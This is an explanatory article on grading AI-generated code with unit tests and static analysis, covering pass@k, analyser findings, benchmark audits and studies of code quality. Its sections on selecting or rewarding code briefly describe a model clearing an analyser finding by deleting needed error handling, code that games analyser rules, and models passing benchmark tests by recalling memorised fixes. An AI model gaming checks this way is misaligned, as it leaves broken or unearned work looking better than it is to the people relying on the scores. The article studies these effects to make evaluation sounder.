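# Grading AI-Generated Code with Static Analysis Alongside Unit Tests

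## What unit tests and static analysis each measure

AI-generated code is usually graded with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. The grader counts how often the model's code passes. Static analysis examines source code without running it, using tools called analysers that report where the code breaks a rule or compute a number for how complicated it is. Unit tests give evidence about what a program does on the tested inputs, while analysers give evidence about how the code is written, from which a grader can infer, with less certainty, how it will behave and how hard it will be to change.

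### Grading by unit tests

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the method that benchmarks of short functions still use. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because models train on much of the public code on GitHub, which already includes solutions to older problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's first line and a short description of the task, then writes the function's body. The grader runs the tests in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the machine, because nobody has checked what the code might do.

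A sample counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem, with no partial credit. Earlier work often compared the model's text with a reference solution, but a program can do the same job as the reference and look nothing like it. Chen and colleagues also point out that human developers judge code by tests, and that most teams will not merge new code until it passes some.

A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. The standard score, pass@k, is therefore the estimated probability that at least one of k samples passes all of a task's tests. Pass@1 fits a user who takes the first answer, while a larger k fits one who can try several answers and has the tests needed to find one that works.

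The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result jumps about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k of the n samples, and the numerator counts the ways to pick k samples that all failed. Their ratio is the share of selections with no working program, and the estimate is one minus that share. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

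If c = 3 of n = 10 samples are correct, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten samples, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. From k = 8 to k = 10, the estimate is 1, because any eight of these samples must include a correct one. The estimate cannot be computed for k above 10. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to report k up to 100.

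For k = 5, putting the observed 0.30 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.832 instead of 0.917. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased, giving values that are too low on average when k is above 1. It treats the five picks as if the same failed sample could be picked twice.

### What an analyser reports

A finding is one report by an analyser that the code breaks a rule at a given place. For example, Pylint, a widely used analyser for Python, has a rule called *dangerous-default-value / W0102*, and each finding under it points to a function whose argument has a risky default value. No one has to write tests for the code first, so a grader can apply the same rules to programs for thousands of different tasks. The grader first needs a sense of how much each signal implies about the code, because smells, suspected bugs and scores differ a good deal in this.

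A code smell is a feature of working code that suggests it will be hard to understand or change. Kent Beck coined the term. In the chapter "Bad Smells in Code" of their book on refactoring, Fowler and Beck list 24 smells, including duplicated code, long functions, long parameter lists and unclear names. *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) quotes Fowler's definition of a smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system", so a smell does not always mean there is a deeper problem. Fowler and Beck decline to say how many lines make a function too long, because they think no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition. An automatic smell detector needs a threshold, so its findings depend on the one someone chose.

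Bug finders are static analysers that look for patterns likely to cause wrong behaviour at run time. Each finding is a prediction that the code will misbehave on some input, and it can be a false alarm. For example, Pylint flags mutable default arguments, which do no harm if the function never alters them. Many security findings are also predictions of this kind, since they identify patterns that an attacker could exploit.

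Complexity and maintainability scores apply to a whole function or file rather than a particular line. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, cognitive complexity gives extra weight to nesting, and the maintainability index combines several such measures into one number. No score is a mistake in itself. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) treats size and complexity as neutral descriptions of structure, because a low score can come from concise code or from code that leaves out part of the task.

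Static analysis tools mix these signals. Pylint sorts its findings into categories that include convention (style), refactor (needlessly complex structure), warning and error. Huang and colleagues count the first two towards maintainability and the last two towards reliability. SonarQube labels its findings by maintainability, reliability and security. A total issue count from either tool therefore combines style complaints with probable crashes.

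### Correctness, reliability, maintainability and security

The second edition of ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides software product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Correctness is part of functional suitability and means that the product gives accurate results to its intended users.

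A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, covers measurement. Its current draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) separates inherent measures, which are typically static, from behavioural measures, which need the code to run. The table lists the four characteristics that matter most here and the kind of evidence that unit tests and static analysis can supply for each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Evidence from running the code | Evidence from reading it |
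|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability, including correctness | The product does what its users need, with accurate results | Unit tests | Very little |
| Reliability | It performs its functions for a set period without interruptions or failures | Failures during testing and operation | Suspected bugs |
| Security | It protects data and withstands attack | Trial attacks | Risky patterns |
| Maintainability | Its maintainers can modify it effectively and efficiently | None directly; the time that real changes take | Smells, complexity scores, coding rules |

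Under maintainability, the draft standard lists static measures, such as the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity stays below a threshold set by each project and the share that conform to coding rules. It also lists the time that modifications took compared with the time expected, which is much closer to what maintainability means. A function that a model has just written has no modification history, so graders use smells and complexity scores instead. The draft recommends static measures that are strongly related to the behaviour they should predict, so graders ought to ask for evidence that smells and complexity scores predict maintainability.

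Kadam (2026) leaves reliability out of *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of techniques for improving model-written code, because single-function and single-repository tasks rarely allow anyone to measure it. Huang and colleagues include it and estimate it from Pylint's warnings and errors and SonarQube's reliability findings. Either choice can work, as long as readers remember that the second predicts reliability from the code's text rather than measuring it as the code runs over time. Kadam treats correctness as a control on every other measure, because a technique that makes code tidier but breaks it has not improved its quality.

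### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a model is asked to complete a function that collects the whole numbers from a spreadsheet column. The description inside the function is the specification, and the model has written the rest.

```python
def read_numbers(cells, numbers=[]):
    """Add each whole number in cells to numbers; return numbers.

    Without a second argument, start from an empty list.
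    Skip text that is not a whole number.
    A cell that is None must raise TypeError.
    """
    for cell in cells:
        if cell != "":
            if cell != "-":
                try:
                    numbers.append(int(cell))
                except Exception:
                    pass
    return numbers
```

The task comes with three tests, and the function passes all of them.

```python
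assert read_numbers(["3", "x", "5"]) == [3, 5]
assert read_numbers(["7", "-"], []) == [7]
assert read_numbers([""], [1]) == [1]
```

The first defect is the default value, `numbers=[]`. Python creates that list once, when it defines the function, and every call without a second argument adds to the same list. After the first test, `read_numbers(["8"])` returns `[3, 5, 8]` where the specification requires `[8]`. Programmers have long made this mistake. Lundh (2005), in *bug or feature?*, answered a question about it on a Python mailing list by pointing to a warning already in the official tutorial. Pylint's W0102 rule checks for it. A better test would also catch it, but that test has to call the function twice in the same process without the second argument, and only one of the three tests omits that argument.

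The exception handler is too broad. The function needs to skip text such as "x", for which Python raises a `ValueError`, but `except Exception` catches almost every kind of error. When a cell is `None`, the function continues without raising an error, although the specification requires a `TypeError`. A test could catch this too, because the specification mentions `None`. Without that line, a test writer would have had no reason to expect an error, but the handler would still be risky. For example, if a later maintainer misspells a name inside the `try` block, the function will skip every cell and return an empty list without reporting the error.

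The nesting is a different sort of defect. Both `if` lines are useless, since Python already raises a `ValueError` for an empty cell or a lone dash and the handler skips it. Removing them wouldn't change the function's result for any possible cell, so no test of outputs can detect them. Nor can such a test detect a misleading variable name or a duplicated block of code. But the next person to read the function has to work out whether the two conditions are there for a reason. A score based on the number of branches or the nesting depth does reflect them.

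Here is a repaired version without the description. It passes the same three tests, so a grade based only on those tests would be the same for both versions.

```python
def read_numbers(cells, numbers=None):
    if numbers is None:
        numbers = []
    for cell in cells:
        try:
            numbers.append(int(cell))
        except ValueError:
            pass
    return numbers
```

Static analysers miss at least as much as unit tests do, because they generally don't check whether code gives the right answers. Changing `int(cell)` to `int(cell) + 1` makes every answer wrong, but the code stays just as tidy and a typical analyser reports nothing new. Removing the loop altogether improves the complexity score, even though the function then does none of its work. This is why Huang and colleagues also run a separate analysis of the programs that passed their tests.

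### What people use the signals for

The simplest use of static analysis is to score a model. A grader runs the model on a fixed set of tasks, analyses the generated code, and reports findings and complexity next to pass@k. The scores have no effect on the code.

Test results and static analysis findings can also help to choose or revise a model's output. A developer might generate ten samples, discard those that fail the tests and keep the one with the fewest findings. A program could also return the findings to the model and ask for a new version, perhaps several times. It should also run the tests on each new version, because a model could clear the finding on the broad handler above by deleting the `try` block, which would make the function crash on "x".

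The third use is in training, where some developers include static analysis findings in the reward, the score a model is trained to increase, so that code with fewer findings gets a higher reward. This affects everything the model writes afterwards.

A poor analyser rule produces a misleading number when it is only used to score a model. It does more harm when it is used to select, revise or reward code, because it then also favours code that avoids the rule, whether that code is good or bad. A later count with the same analyser will show an improvement either way. Kadam therefore recommends at least one held-out measure for each aspect of quality, meaning one that was not used to select or revise the code or to train the model.

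## Deciding whether passing tests is enough

Code that passes its tests can still be unsatisfactory for two reasons. The tests may be too weak to catch behaviour that breaks the specification, or the code may behave correctly but have a fault that no test of outputs can detect. The `read_numbers` function had both problems. Its tests missed the bug caused by its shared default list, and its two useless conditions had no effect on its output.

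Someone who finds wrong code among the passing samples should write better tests first, since analysers catch few wrong answers. If the tests are already thorough, they will learn more from an analyser or a human reviewer than from more tests.

### Tests that pass wrong code or fail correct code

HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, which leaves many inputs untested. Kadam reports that when EvalPlus extended the benchmark to 80 times as many tests, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. The models' ranking also changed, so the original tests had inflated some models' scores more than others.

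The extended version, HumanEval+, is now too easy to show much difference between models. In Kadam's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96.40% of its problems on the first attempt, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, solved 96.06%. On problems from programming contests held after July 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.82% and Gemma 4 31B scored 27.68%. Kadam suspects the HumanEval+ problems were in the models' training data, but scores this close to 100% would hide much of the difference even if they weren't.

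Much the same has happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. In each task, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem, and must write a patch, or set of code changes, to fix it. The grader runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the project's developers fixed the problem and should pass with the model's patch, while the second checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. By September 1, 2026, the top system scored 97.00% and the third scored 96.20%, according to Kadam.

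The best-known audit of the benchmark found mainly that its tests were too strict, although a score of 97% might suggest that they are too lenient. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention.

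One task asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers happened to write as part of their fix, so a model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error. In another task, the tests cover all three problems that the original patch fixed, but the model receives a description of only one.

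OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. Even if all of those are sound, the audit's figure still amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the share lower, at 5% to 10%.

Those 82 tasks make the 97% harder to interpret. A system with that score fails 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 that OpenAI's reviewers judged to be seriously flawed. It could pass them by guessing what the tests require or by having seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and each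 could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, so a pass on those tasks may reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers found that many tests were too strict, while others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review that relied mainly on AI agents put it at 4.1%. OpenAI attributes the faults to developers writing tests to check one specific change, not to judge other people's solutions to the same problem.

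Anyone who builds a benchmark from a project's history faces this problem. Reading a sample of the passing programs will reveal tests that are too weak, but finding tests that are too strict requires reading a sample of the failing programs as well.

### What SonarQube finds in generated Java

For the second gap, people most often want to cite *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025). Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and ran SonarQube on every file with its default set of about 550 rules. All three work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube and gains if readers conclude that generated code needs static analysis.

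The tasks came from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, and from a third benchmark, ComplexCodeEval. Code from all three was analysed, but unit tests were run only on code from the first two.

Between 90% and 93% of the findings in each model's code were code smells. Suspected bugs made up 5% to 8%, and security vulnerabilities about 2%. The mix of smells varied by model. Unused or redundant code accounted for 43% of the smells from OpenCoder-8B, the smallest model, but 15% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.

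Short unit tests miss some of the rarer problems that static analysis finds. In Claude Sonnet 4's code, one rule flagged 54 places where a program opens a file or network connection but may not close it. A program with this fault will usually pass a brief test and fail only after hours of use. Another rule found hard-coded passwords in the output of all five models. SonarQube gave its highest severity level to between 56% and 71% of each model's vulnerabilities, compared with about 0.3% of the model's smells. Smells outnumber vulnerabilities by roughly 40 to 1 or more, so a total count of findings would barely change if every vulnerability disappeared.

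The next table gives the main results. The figures per task are the published totals divided by 4,442.

| Model | Tests passed (pass@1) | Lines of code per task | Findings per task | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 83 | 1.63 | 19.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 65 | 1.48 | 22.82 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 47 | 1.23 | 26.08 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 44 | 1.16 | 26.20 |
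| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 27 | 0.88 | 32.45 |

Sabra and colleagues conclude that there is no direct correlation between a model's pass@1 and the number of findings in its passing solutions. Their published figures do not establish this, because they do not separate findings in passing solutions from those in failing ones. Their "issues per passing task" divides all of a model's findings, including those in programs that failed, by an estimated number of passes. For Claude Sonnet 4, that is 7,225 findings divided by 77.04% of 4,442 tasks, or 2.11. The estimate also assumes that the model would have passed the untested ComplexCodeEval tasks at the same rate as the other tasks. Many of the passing programs very probably have findings, but these figures cannot show how many.

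Across the five models in the table, pass@1 correlates with findings per task at r = +0.94 and with findings per 1,000 lines at r = −0.89. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (both rise together in a straight line). Models with higher pass@1 tend to leave more findings per solution but fewer per line, because they write much more code.

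Whether the count of findings per task or their density is the fairer measure depends on what a model's extra code does. The count per task is fairer if the extra code is padding, since maintainers inherit more findings without any benefit, but density is fairer if the code handles errors that shorter solutions ignore. Five models are too few to settle much, but a result that reverses depending on which measure is used is weak evidence that test scores and code quality are unrelated. Huang and colleagues, who studied 73 models, also found that some differences in raw counts shrank or reversed after they adjusted for code size.

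### What maintainers reject

An analyser's findings matter only if somebody would object to the code. One way to find out is to show test-passing patches to the people who decide what goes into a project. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has done this on a small scale with its own staff and on a larger scale with project maintainers.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the smaller trial. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' main code.

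None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting, typing or lint problems (lint problems are the minor rule violations that tools like Pylint report), and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One did not implement the core function correctly, even though it passed the tests. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole job. These are rough estimates based on four patches, and the two projects have stricter standards than most.

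In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Without being told who had written each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal.

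Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides every merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the agents' test-passing patches. The adjusted merge score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so one project's merge rate is a poor guide to another's.

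Judging by the maintainers' reasons, this gap has more than one cause. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of problems changed as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely changed, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

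An analyser could have caught some of the quality problems, especially breaches of a project's written formatting rules. It would have been less likely to catch breaches of conventions that the maintainers know but have never put into a configuration file.

METR also checked whether tests were rejecting valid patches, the fault OpenAI found, by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. Both results can be right because they come from different samples. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

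Some conditions of METR's review put the agents at a disadvantage. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after the first review. The maintainers also had no automatic style checks or test runs. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier trial. METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems.

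Every model in METR's study is more than a year old. Kadam gives more recent figures from FrontierCode, a benchmark that reports both the share of correct patches and a combined score that includes a code-quality rubric. In October 2026, applying the rubric lowered frontier models' scores by 1.25 to 7.59 points, far less than the gap METR measured. The gap may be smaller because models have improved or because a fixed rubric is easier to satisfy than a maintainer, but the two studies differ too much to tell which.

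Security is a bigger problem for current models. On SusVibes, a benchmark that runs separate functional and security tests on agents' patches, Kadam found that each frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Security tests can catch these failures where someone has written them, but most projects' functional tests were not designed to do so.

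### Do better models write cleaner code?

If test results and analyser findings were unrelated, a model that topped a test-based leaderboard could easily write the messiest code. Kadam checked for a relationship in thirteen models that were current in October 2026. Kadam measured correctness on the contest problems from after July 1, which none of the models could have seen in training, and ran SonarQube on code the models wrote for other benchmarks. Every program came from a single attempt.

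Across the models, pass@1 correlated with maintainability findings per 1,000 lines at r = −0.96, so the models that solved more problems had a much lower density of findings. The correlation for security findings, measured the same way, was −0.97, but pass@1 correlated only weakly with two measures of how efficiently the code ran, at 0.22 and 0.15.

Kadam's other measures make it unlikely that better models lowered these densities only by writing more lines, which the Sonar figures suggest can happen. An LLM judge, a language model that rated the code's readability and maintainability against a written rubric, gave scores that correlated with pass@1 at 0.90, and Kadam designed the judging to control for length. The share of programs that were both correct and secure, as determined by tests and simulated attacks, correlated with pass@1 at 0.95 and 0.97 on two benchmarks. These two high correlations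 are less surprising because only correct programs could count.

Kadam computed the maintainability figures on all programs, including those that gave wrong answers, so the figures do not show how the models' correct programs compare. Comparing only the correct programs could give a weaker or stronger result.

The built-in overlap is more serious in an older paper, *Beyond Correctness* (2024), which reports correlations above 0.85 between readability and correctness across 28 models. Its readability score is the share of programs that follow a readability instruction and also pass the tests. A model that fails more tests therefore gets a lower readability score, however clear its code is.

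Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) report a result in *Benchmarking the Titans* that seems to contradict Kadam's. They had four models each write C# solutions to 85 tasks adapted from HumanEval, then scored the 340 programs on the percentage of test assertions passed and on a composite quality scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between the two scores was r = 0.075, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that correctness and structural quality are independent and that readers should not infer one from the other.

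There are reasons to be cautious about this correlation, even though it is reported to three decimal places. The models were old for a 2026 study (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3) and the tasks were easy, so only 16 of the 340 programs failed. At least four of those failures came from a single task, on which every model scored exactly 75%. When nearly every program passes, correctness varies little, which weakens any correlation with quality. Even if failing programs were a full standard deviation worse in quality than passing ones, which would be a large difference, r would be only about 0.21 with so few failures. It would be about 0.45 if half the programs had failed.

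The quality score has its own problem because correctness is one of its five equally weighted parts. Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a version without correctness to future work. Including correctness affects one of their more striking claims, that the quality of GPT-4's code collapsed when it failed, with the average score falling from 39.51 to 22.44. GPT-4's six failed programs passed roughly half of their assertions on average. If the score uses that percentage directly, about 10 of the 17 lost points come from counting the failed tests a second time.

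### Why models can line up when programs do not

Even if both correlations were exact, they would not conflict, because Kadam correlated thirteen averages, one for each model, while Ghalandarian and colleagues correlated 340 individual programs. Averaging over hundreds of programs removes most of the chance variation between programs and leaves the differences between models.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each model contributes the same number of programs and that, within any one model's output, passing has nothing to do with finding density. The correlation across all the individual programs is then

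$$r_{\text{programs}} = r_{\text{models}} \times \frac{B_{\text{pass}}}{T_{\text{pass}}} \times \frac{B_{\text{findings}}}{T_{\text{findings}}}$$

B is the standard deviation of the models' averages, and T is the standard deviation across all individual programs. Each fraction is the share of the total spread that remains when only the models' averages vary.

In an invented but plausible example, models pass 50% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models. Each program either passes or fails, so the standard deviation across programs is 50 points and the first fraction is 20/50, or 0.4. The models' average finding densities have a standard deviation of 3 per 1,000 lines, and the densities of individual programs have a standard deviation of 30, so the second fraction is 3/30, or 0.1. A spread of 30 is normal for short programs, because a 20-line program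 has a density of 0 if it has no findings, 50 if it has one and 100 if it has two.

With Kadam's correlation of −0.96 across models, the correlation across programs is −0.96 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about −0.04. An almost perfect correlation across models is therefore close to zero across programs, even though the models are the same.

Real data won't follow this exactly, because passing and quality can also be related within one model's output. Task difficulty can make that relation positive or negative. Hard tasks tend to need complicated code, and Ghalandarian and colleagues found that the complexity of any two models' solutions to the same tasks correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. Models also fail hard tasks more often, so failing code may score worse in static analysis. But some programs fail because they leave out the difficult part, which makes them look simpler than they should and can partly cancel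 the first effect.

The four models in the C# study passed between 96% and 99% of assertions on average, so B for correctness was close to zero and differences between models could hardly have shown up. The study also used a different language and a different measure of quality from Kadam's, so averaging may explain only part of the contrast. The cleanest check would be to compute both correlations from one set of programs, which any grader who keeps the results for each program can do.

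### Choosing a model and accepting a patch

When one model has a much higher pass rate than another, its code will probably also have fewer analyser findings per line. Running an analyser on both would seldom change which one someone chooses, unless they care about findings per task and the stronger model writes far more code. Speed has to be measured separately either way.

People often have to choose between models with similar scores, and the correlation of −0.96 is little help with that choice. Much of the correlation comes from the wide range of scores among Kadam's thirteen models, from about 22% to 70% on the contest problems. The three closed models all scored between 66.79% and 69.82%. Kadam's margin of error for comparing two techniques on this benchmark was about six points, so a three-point difference between models is weak evidence about which is more correct, and even weaker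 evidence about which writes cleaner code. An analyser can provide information about such models that the test scores do not.

A high correlation also does not show that the best model's code is good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than three times as many of the contest problems as gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model, but it had only 27% fewer maintainability findings per 1,000 lines (21.37 against 29.22). A team that could not accept the weaker model's rate of findings would probably still need to check the stronger model's code.

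A model's average is a poor guide to any single patch. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.075 means that correctness accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in the quality score. When several patches all pass, the tests cannot rank them, so a reviewer needs another basis for choosing, such as an analyser, a rubric or a person's reading of the code.

The reviewer should still look at the tests before the findings. A pass is weak evidence if the tests never exercise the behaviour that the patch changes, and a clean analyser report doesn't strengthen it. When the tests do exercise that behaviour, the findings can direct the reviewer to particular lines, such as one that opens a connection the code never closes. The reviewer should defer to the findings only as far as they match human judgements of quality. METR's maintainers raised objections that a default rule set is unlikely to cover,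 such as unfamiliarity with a project's conventions.

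## Choosing and configuring smell detectors and bug finders

How much a grader can trust a finding depends on how the analyser reached it. A report that a function has six parameters is almost never wrong, although people may disagree about how many are too many. Reporting that an attacker could reach a database query requires assumptions about code the analyser may not have analysed.

### How an analyser reaches a finding

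Most analysers begin as a compiler does, by parsing the source code into a syntax tree, which keeps the program's structure and drops its spacing. This Python function counts the rows in a database table:

```python
def count_rows(cursor, table):
    cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {}".format(table))
```

The tree for its second line looks roughly like this:

```text
call to cursor.execute
└── argument: call to format
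    ├── text: "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {}"
    └── argument: table
```

Code with a syntax error has no complete syntax tree, so most rules cannot run on it. This is a small problem for Python. *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025), a thesis on three open-weight models, found that 98.5% of their programs parsed. It left the rest out of the analysis.

The simplest rules look for particular shapes in the tree. Bandit, a security analyser for Python, flags the line above under rule B608 because the code inserts a value into text that looks like a database query. If attackers could choose the table name, they could add their own commands. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) shows Bandit flagging a nearly identical line that GPT-4 wrote. The rule examines only this expression, so Bandit reports the same finding whether the name comes from a public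 web form or from a fixed list in the program.

Matching shapes also produces style findings. Pylint's rule R1705 flags the `else` below, because the function has already returned if the condition was true:

```python
def sign(n):
    if n < 0:
        return -1
    else:
        return 1
```

Smell detectors often count something and compare it with a threshold. Pylint's default limit is five arguments per function, so this one breaks the rule:

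```python
def book(name, email, room, start, end, guests):
    ...
```

Raising the limit to six would remove the finding. Long-method rules work the same way, with a limit on lines or statements.

Other rules follow values through the program. The Java method below has two faults of this kind:

```java
String city(Map<String, Address> book, String name) {
    String key = name.trim();
    Address a = book.get(name);
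    if (a == null) {
        log.warn("No address for " + name);
    }
    return a.city;
}
```

The analyser reports the first issue because no later line reads `key`. The unused assignment probably reflects a real mistake, since the author must have meant to look up the trimmed name. The analyser finds the second issue by tracing both branches of the `if`. When `a` is null, the method logs a warning and continues to the last line, where `a.city` crashes. If the calling code only passes names that are in the book, the crash can't happen and the finding is a false alarm.

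No analyser can decide for all programs whether a given line will ever misbehave. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) ran Infer, Meta's bug finder, on C programs written by four open-weight models. They note that Infer both misses real issues and reports false ones, and they checked its false alarms by hand. Depending on the model, 87% to 96% of programs were free of safety issues by this measure, but only 46% to 65% passed their tests.

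Security analysers often trace untrusted input, a method known as taint analysis. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, describe it in terms of three lists. Sources are places where untrusted data enters, sinks are operations that are dangerous if such data reaches them, and sanitisers are steps that make the data safe. The analyser builds a graph whose nodes are expressions and statements and whose edges show where data or control can flow. It reports a path v₁, …, vₖ through this graph if

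$$v_1 \in \text{Sources}, \qquad v_k \in \text{Sinks}, \qquad v_i \notin \text{Sanitisers for every } i$$

In this piece of a web application, `request.args` is a source and `open` is a sink:

```python
@app.route("/file")
def show():
    name = request.args["name"]
    return open("/srv/docs/" + name).read()
```

A visitor who sends `../../etc/passwd` as the name gets a system file instead of a document. Each kind of vulnerability needs its own lists of sources and sinks, and the analyser will miss a flaw if the relevant source or sink is not listed.

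Type checkers compare the kind of value that code supplies with the kind that the receiving code declares. In the next example, `input` returns text, but `double` declares that it takes a whole number:

```python
def double(n: int) -> int:
    return n * 2

print(double(input("Number: ")))
```

If the user types 5, the program prints 55, because multiplying text in Python repeats it. The type checker mypy reports the mismatch, so this is one of the few wrong answers that static analysis can catch. If the model had written `def double(n):` with no declared types, mypy would have reported nothing. A count of type errors can therefore favour a model that declares fewer types, unless the grader also records how much of the code has type declarations.

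### Comparing the tools

The table covers eight widely used analysers. Their labels describe different things, so a grader cannot add up "warnings" from several tools.

| Tool | Languages | What it mainly detects | Does it need a build? | How it labels findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint | Python | Style, smells and suspected bugs | No, but some rules need the imported libraries | Convention, refactor, warning, error or fatal |
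| Ruff | Python | Style, smells and suspected bugs, with many rules taken from other tools | No | By rule family, such as S for security |
| PMD | Java and several others | Smells, style and some suspected bugs | No, but compiled classes make some Java rules more accurate | Priority 1 (highest) to 5 |
| SpotBugs | Java | Suspected bugs, such as null dereferences | Yes | Rank 1 (most serious) to 20, plus a confidence level |
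| SonarQube | Many | Smells, suspected bugs and vulnerabilities | Normally yes for Java, no for Python | Severity, from info to blocker |
| CodeQL | Several | Mainly security flaws, often by tracing data | Depends on the language and settings | Error, warning or recommendation, with a separate security score |
| Clang-Tidy | C and C++ | Suspected bugs, style and outdated constructs | It needs the compiler settings but not a finished build | By rule family, such as bugprone or readability |
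| mypy | Python | Mismatched types | No, but it needs type information for libraries | Error, with a code for the kind of mismatch |

Whether a tool needs compiled code matters more for generated code than for a finished project, because a model's answer may be a single function that cannot compile. *Quieting the Static* (2023) explains that SpotBugs works on bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. If the code doesn't compile, SpotBugs has nothing to analyse, and a careless script would record zero findings. The grader should record a missing result instead, because otherwise programs that don't compile will appear to be the cleanest.

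According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL first turns the source code into a database, which includes a graph of how data moves, and then runs queries that each look for a particular weakness. This makes it easy to add a query for a new weakness, but the results depend heavily on which queries someone runs.

Severity labels are a weak guide to which findings matter. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) compared SpotBugs's labels with the severity of known bugs in two collections of Java bugs, and found that the tool often underrated their severity. A grader who kept only findings with the top severity label would miss some of the most serious bugs.

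For short Python tasks, Pylint or Ruff is a sensible start, with mypy if the prompt asks for type declarations. Running Pylint and Ruff together mostly produces duplicate warnings. For Java, PMD and SpotBugs overlap less, since PMD mainly looks for smells and SpotBugs for likely crashes. CodeQL takes longer to set up, but is worth using when the code handles untrusted input. It can trace more when the grader supplies a whole application rather than a single function.

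### How far the tools disagree

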